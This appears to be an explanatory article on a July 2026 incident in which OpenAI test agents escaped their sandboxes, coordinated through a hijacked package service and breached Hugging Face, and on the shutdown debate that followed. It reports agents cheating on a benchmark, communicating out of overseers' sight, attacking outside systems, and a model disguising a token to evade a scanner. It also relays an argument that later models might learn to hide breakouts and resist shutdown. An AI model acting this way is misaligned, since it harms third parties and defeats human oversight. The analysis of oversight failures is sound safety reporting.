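# OpenAI's shutdown of a research model after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

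## The July 2026 breach and the model behind it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated computer environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI then shut that model down, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Washington that the shutdown was permanent. The press also asked whether OpenAI had paused some of its other development work.

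Most of the detail about the breach comes from two reports dated August 26, 2026. One is OpenAI's technical account of what its agents did and how its staff responded. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an outside view based on message logs and transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

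### Models, agents and sandboxes

A model like OpenAI's is a computer program whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so a single model usually has several. Running a trained model to answer a question or do a job is called inference.

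In reinforcement learning (RL), one stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader measures only what its designers thought to measure, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behavior that maximizes the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the program steering the boat kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course.

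An agent is a running copy of a model that has tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a task to work through step by step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working with little to no human oversight. One model can power thousands of agents at once. Each runs separately, so what one agent finds out reaches another only if there is some channel between them.

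OpenAI's agents work inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems. For many tasks, OpenAI also cut off internet access. Agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them get it through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that many sandboxes shared. Artifactory could access the internet to download packages. Agents ended up using it both to get out of their sandboxes and to communicate with each other.

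OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym when the breach happened. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks, each built on a security flaw that once affected real software. The agent receives a demonstration that the flaw exists and must turn it into a working attack, then prove that the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most a model could do.

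### Early signs in May and June

The problems began in training, two months before the breach. On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, a package service, but left a file there. On May 12 another agent, which needed a different file, left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26 agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

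An internal team saw some of this in late May. Clearer signs came on June 26, when agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced it to the test, noted that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage.

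Security staff investigated on July 5, found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline. They reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and brought up a fresh copy, which wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant that agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

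Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described all this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI more or less agreed. On August 26, it wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary post that they "should have".

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet on July 8, within a day of the restart. That evening one of them set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone, and more than 50 found the board within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Most of these were about ways to cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, because the agents were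 looking for material there that would help them pass.

On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the agents got a Hugging Face production server to disclose confidential data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a production server there. According to OpenAI, they went from a foothold on a single server process to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

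About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack once it was under way. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them, including the ones coordinating the work, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs but could not establish what it was. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

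By then agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They had also taken production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), though most of the actions failed, as Forlini noted in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

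Forlini dates the start of the attack to July 9, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 to 13. Both can be correct if Forlini counts the preparations, including the takeover of the application on Modal, as part of the attack.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data.

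OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach through an alert about a different target, its own network. Agents had turned back to that network after July 13, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a research cluster. That day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory accounts, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the July 16 incident, and other traces also matched. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

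The alert came eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face had detected the intruders and shut them out on its own, before OpenAI knew that it had a problem outside the company. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models.

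### The research model

OpenAI has used several names for the model that drove most of the breach. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested a coming product. A week later the company added to the same page that the model was an "internal-only research prototype" it had never intended to release. The August summary post calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. Wijk and colleagues use another OpenAI term, "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The plainest name for it is "the research model".

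The research model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available OpenAI model that also took part in the breach. OpenAI said in July that the research model was more capable. If so, the difference probably lay more in training than in size. Its training included working at a problem for a long time and collaborating with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for internal research. It appears to have been trained recently. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a chronology drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to June 11. That is almost certainly the same model, and by June 26 an agent running on it was already using stolen administrator access to Artifactory.

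Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply without the usual refusals, and that researchers had not deliberately built it to show dangerous tendencies. OpenAI cited intellectual property in removing from their report some context about how it had trained and used the model. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models, which the phrase "never intended for release" does not rule out.

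Two other OpenAI models are easy to mistake for this one. One is a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI described pausing it the day before admitting its role in the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* treats the escape as a separate incident. The other is an internal model running agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. It belongs to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release at the time, but had different late-stage training, and OpenAI did not plan to release it either. OpenAI says this model was involved in the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, not the one at Hugging Face.

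### GPT-5.6 Sol's part

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wijk and colleagues, who could not rule out a small contribution from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was somewhat larger, about a tenth, among the transcripts that OpenAI pulled by searching for agents that had used the message board (122 of 1,196). These shares do not measure how prone each model was to break out, because they also depend on how many copies of each OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

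The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also had a narrower role at Hugging Face, though not a trivial one. One confirmed that exposed credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another repeated an attack that other agents had worked out and ran code on an additional production server, but failed to get deeper. A third copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. Agents running on the research model carried out the main chain of compromise, from the first server to the clusters and the private code.

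The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test also differed from the one customers use, because OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards and without its cyber filters. But it had the same weights as the product already on sale, which OpenAI kept available after deactivating the research model.

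## What Altman said in Washington and how it was read

OpenAI's public description of the research model changed twice between July 21 and July 30, 2026. In the July 21 post admitting its role in the breach, OpenAI called the model a "pre-release model" and did not mention shutting it down. It said it was putting strict controls on the configuration of its infrastructure, "at the cost of research velocity", until the vulnerabilities had patches, investigating with Hugging Face, and adding protections around future training and tests. Readers could not tell from the post whether OpenAI's researchers were still using the model.

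AI executives asked for more detail. On July 24, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company was "still really doing full investigation". The word "pre-release" led people to assume that the model was an upcoming product. On July 26, The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) described the system that Altman was about to present in Washington as the one that had hacked Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post collecting reactions to the breach, had guessed that the model was GPT-6.

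OpenAI corrected this on July 28 in an update to the same page. It said no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and the model in question was an internal-only prototype. It also mentioned the shutdown for the first time, writing that after the incident "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That means OpenAI had stopped using the model, scrambled the stored copy so it could not be read without a key, and cut off access for the researchers who had worked with it. OpenAI did not say when it took these steps or how long they would last.

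Altman went further in Washington that week, saying the model had been "permanently deactivated". The phrase comes from *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune column published on July 30. The column quotes only those two words and doesn't give the day he said them. It was probably July 29, when he spoke to reporters around his meetings with senators. The PYMNTS and American Bazaar accounts of his remarks that day do not include the phrase.

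The word "permanently" was new in Altman's remark to reporters. Such a remark is weaker evidence of company policy than a dated written statement, and OpenAI did not add the word to its page. Its next update there, on July 29, was about outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research were to assess the models' behavior.

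### The Washington visit

Altman was in Washington mainly to talk about OpenAI's next models. Semafor reported that he was due to meet Trump administration officials on July 29 and 30, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as part of an effort to brief policymakers on the company's latest advanced model. On July 29 he met senators including Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted of Ohio and Democrat Raphael Warnock of Georgia, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). He also planned to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and told reporters that he would see Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

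The timing was related to an August 1 deadline for federal agencies to work out how they would assess AI models that companies volunteered. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump had sought access to new models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI therefore had no settled process for showing the government its upcoming model. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg, Politico and CNBC, says Altman would not describe the new model's capabilities. Asked when or whether OpenAI would release it, he answered: "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about."

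Altman said he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with the senators, but it was not the focus of the meetings. The press gave the hack more weight. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the planned meeting with Warner as a follow-up to the breach. Two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government step in when an advanced model escapes human control. Trump told reporters on July 29 that his administration was "looking at controls" on AI. When someone asked Altman that week whether OpenAI's models could have hacked other systems, he said, "I mean, there could be, yeah."

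Altman was more guarded about regulation than some headlines suggested. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by PYMNTS, he was "certainly" supportive of narrower legislation on AI cybersecurity guardrails and had not discussed specific proposals. He said the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability but did not commit to making the tests mandatory.

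The purpose of the trip affects how much weight to give "permanently deactivated". Altman needed officials to be comfortable with a new, more capable model a week after OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into another firm, so he had good reason to describe the shutdown in the firmest terms available. The description may still be true, but the July 28 statement is the one to check it against.

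### Fortune's question

In the July 30 column, Nolan asked, "Has OpenAI already paused some of its AI development?" Her evidence was Altman's remark on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* ("We paused training"), the July 28 update, and the stronger wording he used in Washington. The podcast came out earlier on the same day as the update, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) had already noted on July 29 that the deactivation could mean OpenAI had slowed or stopped research.

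Nolan also linked the shutdown to a wider change of mood. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. Altman told reporters that he agreed with many of its principles and that OpenAI researchers had helped to draft it. Nolan compared the letter to a request for a brake pedal, installed before anyone needed it. If OpenAI had already stopped some of its work, it had independently done a little of what the letter asked the government to make possible.

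The column does not settle the question, partly because its evidence concerns both the shutdown of a model and a pause in training, and a company can do either without the other. "Permanently deactivated" describes one model, so it does not show whether OpenAI paused anything else. Nolan called these striking claims from a company under intense commercial pressure to build more powerful models. The remark applies better to the training pause than to the shutdown, since by OpenAI's account the prototype was never going to be sold.

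### OpenAI's case for containment

OpenAI's argument for the shutdown can be pieced together from its statements in those weeks. Its models had shown they could find and combine zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and use them to get out of an environment OpenAI had considered highly isolated. Until it could build better isolation, running the most capable of those models put other people's systems at risk as well as its own. So OpenAI took the model out of use, accepted slower research, and worked on the defenses. On the podcast, Altman described the problem as how to secure sandboxes "in a world of multiple zero days being chained together".

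On this view, the danger came from high capability and missing safeguards. OpenAI had run the test without its usual cyber filters, and it said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. They went to extreme lengths for that narrow goal, but the company did not describe them as hostile or as wanting anything beyond the answers to the test. If that is right, containment makes sense as an emergency measure while OpenAI looks for the fault.

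*Astral Codex Ten* argued that a real training pause would cut into OpenAI's product cycle and profits, which counts against the theory that the company was playing up the breach as marketing. It added that this argument fails if OpenAI had to stop for unrelated technical reasons and presented the pause as a safety measure. Altman later said in an interview for Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that safety mattered more than any company's momentum, and gave this as the reason for slowing some of OpenAI's research and postponing a large reinforcement-learning run.

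OpenAI did not claim that deactivating the research model would fix the underlying problem. On July 21 it had already written that the incident pointed to a need for stronger alignment (training models to act as their developers intend) and better monitoring of internal tests. So its critics objected less to a false statement than to the impression the shutdown might give the public and officials.

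### Calvin's objection: the training is the cause

According to Nolan, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, warned in a post on X that statements about shutting down one model may give false assurance, because reward hacking has much more to do with training methods than with any particular model.

If shortcuts earn the same reward as honest work, training strengthens the habit of looking for them. Deactivating a model takes only that model out of use. The tasks, graders and reward that strengthened the habit remain, so the next model the company trains on them is likely to pick it up too, and if that model is more capable, it will be better at acting on it.

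Some of what people already knew in July supported this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate OpenAI model that customers were using, had also taken part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on July 22 that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities because it tried to cheat so often in tests.

David Spies, whose analysis Astral Codex Ten quotes, found a related flaw in ExploitGym. Real software has more flaws than the one each task supplies, so an agent can often reach the flag in other ways. The test's designers did not remove these other routes, but had a language model judge afterwards whether the agent had used the intended one. An agent that sees two routes may not know which one will count, and can lose the point for a working attack. Stealing the answer key then looks like the safer choice. The blog's writer worried that OpenAI's training environments could have similar defects,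 which would teach models that honest work scores worse than cheating. But Spies had examined only the test, and its flaws are not evidence about the environments OpenAI uses for training.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research urged caution about this kind of inference. Many people were saying that the breach proved current alignment techniques did not work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models involved, since it often experiments with models that lack such training. If so, the breach would be weak evidence about models that had received it. However, he was not sure that alignment training would have prevented the breach, because publicly released models also cheat in various ways. His point complicates Calvin's but does not refute it, since the cause would still lie in how OpenAI trained the model, though OpenAI's ordinary products might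 not fully share that cause.

### Curran's worry: what later models will read

Andrew Curran, an independent writer on AI, was concerned about the wording. He noted that it had become steadily harsher, from deactivated, encrypted and restricted to "permanently deactivated". Developers had not spoken this way about earlier embarrassments. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it posted racist messages, and its Bing chatbot alarmed users in 2023, but by Curran's account nobody publicly declared either one permanently deactivated.

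The worry arises because developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, which now includes the news coverage of July 2026. Later models may therefore "know" what happened to the research model and how its makers talked about it. Curran did not think the model had bad motives. It was trying to pass its test, and OpenAI shut it down permanently. He feared that a more capable successor might conclude, in the words Nolan quotes, "if you break out, don't ever report it", and that it should not surrender if caught, because "the penalty is death".

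Curran's argument assumes that a later model can apply a story about another AI to its own situation and has some goal that being shut down would frustrate. If so, a public record of severe punishment could make that model harder to oversee, even if the shutdown was the right decision. The argument doesn't require that the research model was conscious or that OpenAI treated it unjustly. Curran expected the problem to get worse if OpenAI's final report on the incident contained more damaging details.

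The part of his lesson about confessing fits the case poorly, because OpenAI found out about the breach through a monitoring alert and no agent had turned itself in. The public record therefore has no example of a model that confessed and suffered for it, and a later model would have to infer from the severity of the response that confessing would be punished. The part about not surrendering has a firmer basis, since OpenAI shut the model down after catching it.

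### The safety experts and OpenAI's own rules

Days before Altman's visit, several AI safety experts had told Fortune that OpenAI might be obliged to pause. In its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. The promise is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to have such a policy.

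Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, describes two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity under the policy. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them across many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

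Calvin, who holds two of the positions in this debate, told Fortune that it "looks awfully like" the research model met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before going any further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought that, on a plain reading of the policy, the models met the criteria, because they had worked by themselves over a weekend, tried different lines of attack on Hugging Face and chained several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if an escape and an attack on another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

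Johnson also recognized that OpenAI could dispute this, because the threshold refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI could argue that a model must also find the most severe kind, such as flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. The second route to Critical seems to fit better, because no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the dispute there would be over whether Hugging Face was "well-defended".

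The experts' impatience followed a dispute in February, when critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it rated High, one level below Critical. The safeguards were meant to protect against a model deceiving its developers or working against them when used heavily inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July breach clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were now.

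OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after its review. The following week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* included the experts' argument among the neglected implications of the breach. In early September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described Astra as the first model to get the Critical designation for cybersecurity, which implies that OpenAI had never given the research model that designation.

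### Where the views part

Some of these positions are compatible. OpenAI may have been right to take the research model out of use even if Calvin is right that the next one will have the same fault. The disagreements are over narrower points.

OpenAI described the shutdown as the removal of a prototype from research, while Curran described it as something closer to an execution. Which description is more accurate depends on what happened to the stored weights and whether anyone can run them again.

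Altman also left unclear what OpenAI had paused. The experts meant a halt that would last until new safeguards were ready, while Altman had said only that "we paused training". Forkast took this to mean training on the one model, and *Astral Codex Ten* noted that he had not said whether the pause covered one model or all of them. OpenAI gave a partial answer in August, when it said that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

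Calvin and OpenAI differ mainly in emphasis over whether the cause is gone. OpenAI stressed the shutdown and the repair of its sandboxes, while Calvin stressed the training. OpenAI moved somewhat closer to his view in August, when its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* listed reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. Curran's question about what later models will learn from the episode would remain even if OpenAI had fixed both its training and its sandboxes.

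## What was switched off, and whether it is permanent

OpenAI had stopped running and training the research model by July 25, 2026, and it locked away the weights. It has not said that it deleted them, so someone with the right keys could run the model again. Most of the dates come from the initial response section of OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the first alert |
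| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut off outbound network access for research sandboxes |
| By July 23 | Had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it |
| July 28 | Announced that it had deactivated the model |
| July 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed earlier |

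The steps on July 19 and 20 stopped the test and removed the agents' footholds. In the first hours of July 20, for example, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. None of this prevented OpenAI's staff from using the research model for other work. The model may still have been running on July 21, when OpenAI told the public about its role in the breach.

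The entries for July 23 and July 25 are hard to reconcile. If all work with the model's family had stopped by July 23, little should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The later step may have extended the halt to the derived models, or the earlier reports may have been incomplete. The checkpoint found on July 29 shows that they were incomplete in at least one case.

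OpenAI describes that checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests that it was available but received few requests. It was evidently still available when OpenAI announced the deactivation on July 28. The announcement may have been literally accurate, because it was about a single model and the checkpoint could have belonged to a closely related one. But readers would have assumed that the shutdown was complete. Altman's "permanently deactivated" probably dates from the day staff shut down this last checkpoint.

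A gap in OpenAI's tools may explain the delay. In August the company was still developing a system to find and halt tests across the organization by type of work, type of agent or task. Without one, responders in July probably had to track down each use of the model separately.

### What each step does

Stopping inference has the most immediate effect, because every agent running on the model stops with it. It does not change the weights.

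Stopping training leaves the model as it was at its last checkpoint. It also removes a risk, since agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory during training. If OpenAI had stopped only ExploitGym, agents in training could have kept looking for ways out.

OpenAI also stopped "derivative models" but did not define the term. It usually means models made by training an existing model further, which start from that model's weights and are likely to keep much of its behavior. The term could also include models trained on the research model's output, a technique called distillation. How much OpenAI shut down depends partly on which meaning it intended.

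OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed "available copies" from the places where researchers had kept them, so a researcher who reran an old job would find no weights to load. The word "available" leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI also removed copies that were harder to reach, such as backups.

Rekeying means encrypting the weights again under a new key, so that people or programs that had the old key can no longer open the stored copy. It does not affect a copy that someone has already taken and decrypted. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that it "began" rekeying the checkpoints but did not say whether it had finished.

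OpenAI did not give a reason for the rekeying either, but its account of the events of July 19 suggests one. That day, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a service where OpenAI stored them. OpenAI does not list keys to model weights among those secrets or report that agents copied any weights, but after such an intrusion, a company would normally replace any key that might have leaked.

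These measures make it hard for a researcher to restart the model out of habit or for an agent to load it with stolen credentials, but OpenAI's leadership could still decide to use it again.

### Deactivation and deletion

To delete a model, a company has to destroy every copy of its weights, including earlier checkpoints and backups. If all the copies are encrypted, destroying every copy of the keys has the same effect. OpenAI has not said that it did either. Its August summary post refers to "quarantining IM1's weights", which normally means isolating them and keeping them. Rekeying the files also suggests that OpenAI wanted to be able to open them again, at least while its investigation continued.

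There are good reasons to keep the weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and testing that directly would require running the model. Lawyers or regulators might also want the weights as evidence. OpenAI has not given its own reason for keeping them.

Most of OpenAI's published research on the causes of the breach did not require a working copy of the model, because staff searched saved records of what agents had done and written during training and tests. One later experiment did need a running model. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks, and compared the results under different instructions. OpenAI did not name the model it used, but the most likely candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had said that the research model was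 unavailable.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model's weights still exist, so Andrew Curran's comparison of the shutdown to a death penalty is too strong and would better fit deletion.

### Who lost access

OpenAI's July 28 phrase "restricted it from research access" means that researchers lost access to the model. Quartz (2026) correctly reported it as a restriction "from" further research access. The phrase is easy to misread as "restricted it *to* research access", but accounts that say researchers kept the model while others lost it are wrong. That reading also makes little sense, because OpenAI had only ever used the model for internal research, so letting researchers keep it would have changed almost nothing.

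Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices on six days between July 29 and August 16 and could not query the model. They report that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI relied on the same July 28 sentence for this claim, so the evidence about its own staff is still OpenAI's word.

### Whether the shutdown is permanent

OpenAI's two August documents do not call the shutdown permanent either, and they do not rule out using the model again.

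The technical report may allow for the model to be switched back on. OpenAI wrote that "Re-enablement of models by OpenAI is workload-specific", meaning that the company decides job by job whether a model may run again. Re-enablement is also subject to limits on the environment, network access and prompts, as well as monitoring and review.

It is unclear whether this sentence covers the research model. It comes directly between the July 25 shutdown of the model and its derivatives and the account of how OpenAI locked up the checkpoints, so it seems to describe how those models could return. But OpenAI had also stopped other work, including lower-risk cybersecurity tests, which it would not clear automatically, and in August it wrote that some research work was "slowly resuming". The sentence may be only about that wider restart. Still, OpenAI made no exception for the research model, and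 this was the obvious place to make one if it had decided never to run the model again.

Only weeks before, OpenAI had also brought back another model it had switched off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this internal model, which escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. It also got around other controls. When a scanner blocked it from using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces that its program reassembled, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

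OpenAI paused access to that model and built new tests from its failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that watched whole sequences of actions and could pause a session. When staff reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out first. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use.

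That is weak evidence about what will happen to the research model. The Hugging Face breach was far more serious, and OpenAI used the stronger word "deactivated" this time instead of "paused". But in the earlier case, OpenAI was willing to repair a model that had broken out of its sandbox and put it back into use. The conditions it set then, closer monitoring and limited access, also resemble the ones in the technical report.

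As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced either deleting the research model or using it again. Altman's word "permanently" is best read as a statement of what the company intended. Keeping that promise would not require OpenAI to delete the model, and the public might not find out if the company used it again.

### What stayed on

OpenAI justified keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale by pointing to the protections that customers' copies have and the test lacked.

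One of these is the set of cyber filters, which OpenAI later evaluated and found would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test the filters but also thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

Another protection is the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model in its products, along with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In the new test of attacks on outside infrastructure, the attack rate with the product's instructions and harness was under 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

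Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

OpenAI also let some agents in the test reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

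All this makes it plausible that an ordinary customer's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have joined the attack. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, called the ones on instructions and auto-review preliminary, and already knew what kind of behavior it was looking for. The figure of under 1% is also relative to how often agents attacked outside systems without the product's protections, a rate OpenAI did not publish. If that rate was 20%, for example, agents with the protections could still attack in up to one run in 500. Ordinary work should give an agent much less reason to try than an impossible hacking task does, though. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers, but it may not protect those who leave it off.

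If these protections make GPT-5.6 Sol safe enough to sell, OpenAI could in principle run the research model behind them too. One reason to treat the research model differently is that it carried out most of the attack. Another is that OpenAI found that probing of systems outside the task had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. But switching it off was also much less disruptive than withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no paying customers. OpenAI has not said how much this affected its decision.

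It is less clear what happened to other internal models. In July, Greg Brockman seemed to leave open whether more than two had taken part, telling Fortune that OpenAI had "mentioned two of them". By August, OpenAI said that two models had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But a third, the internal relative of Astra, had taken part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI stopped the tests in which such agents were running, but its technical report does not mention also deactivating that model or restricting access to its weights.

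## Whether OpenAI had paused development

OpenAI had already paused some of its development when Nolan asked on July 30, 2026 whether it had. The company had stopped many research runs that used its most capable models, and had very probably paused some training of models it meant to release. A week later, it also stopped part of its work on Astra, for a different reason. Product work and other research continued.

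Most of the detail comes from two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). The posts contain few exact dates, so some of the dates below are estimates.

| Work | Stopped | Restarted | First clear public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inference with code execution or internet tools | About July 20 | Partly soon afterwards, then job by job | August 18 |
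| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Between July 20 and August 4, probably by July 28 | Two weeks later | August 18 |
| The largest planned RL run | By August 18, probably in July | August 28 | August 18 |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | August 7 | Job by job, with much of it still paused on August 18 | August 7 |

### What stopped and what continued

Right after the breach, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run in which a frontier model (one of its most capable) could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause affected much more than ExploitGym, because almost every kind of agent needs code or internet tools. It probably began on July 20, when OpenAI cut off outbound network access for its research sandboxes. The company restored a narrower and more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", then went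 through the other jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". On September 1 it added that the pause had included some training for Astra. It used the pause to harden its research environments against attack and extend its monitoring to more runs.

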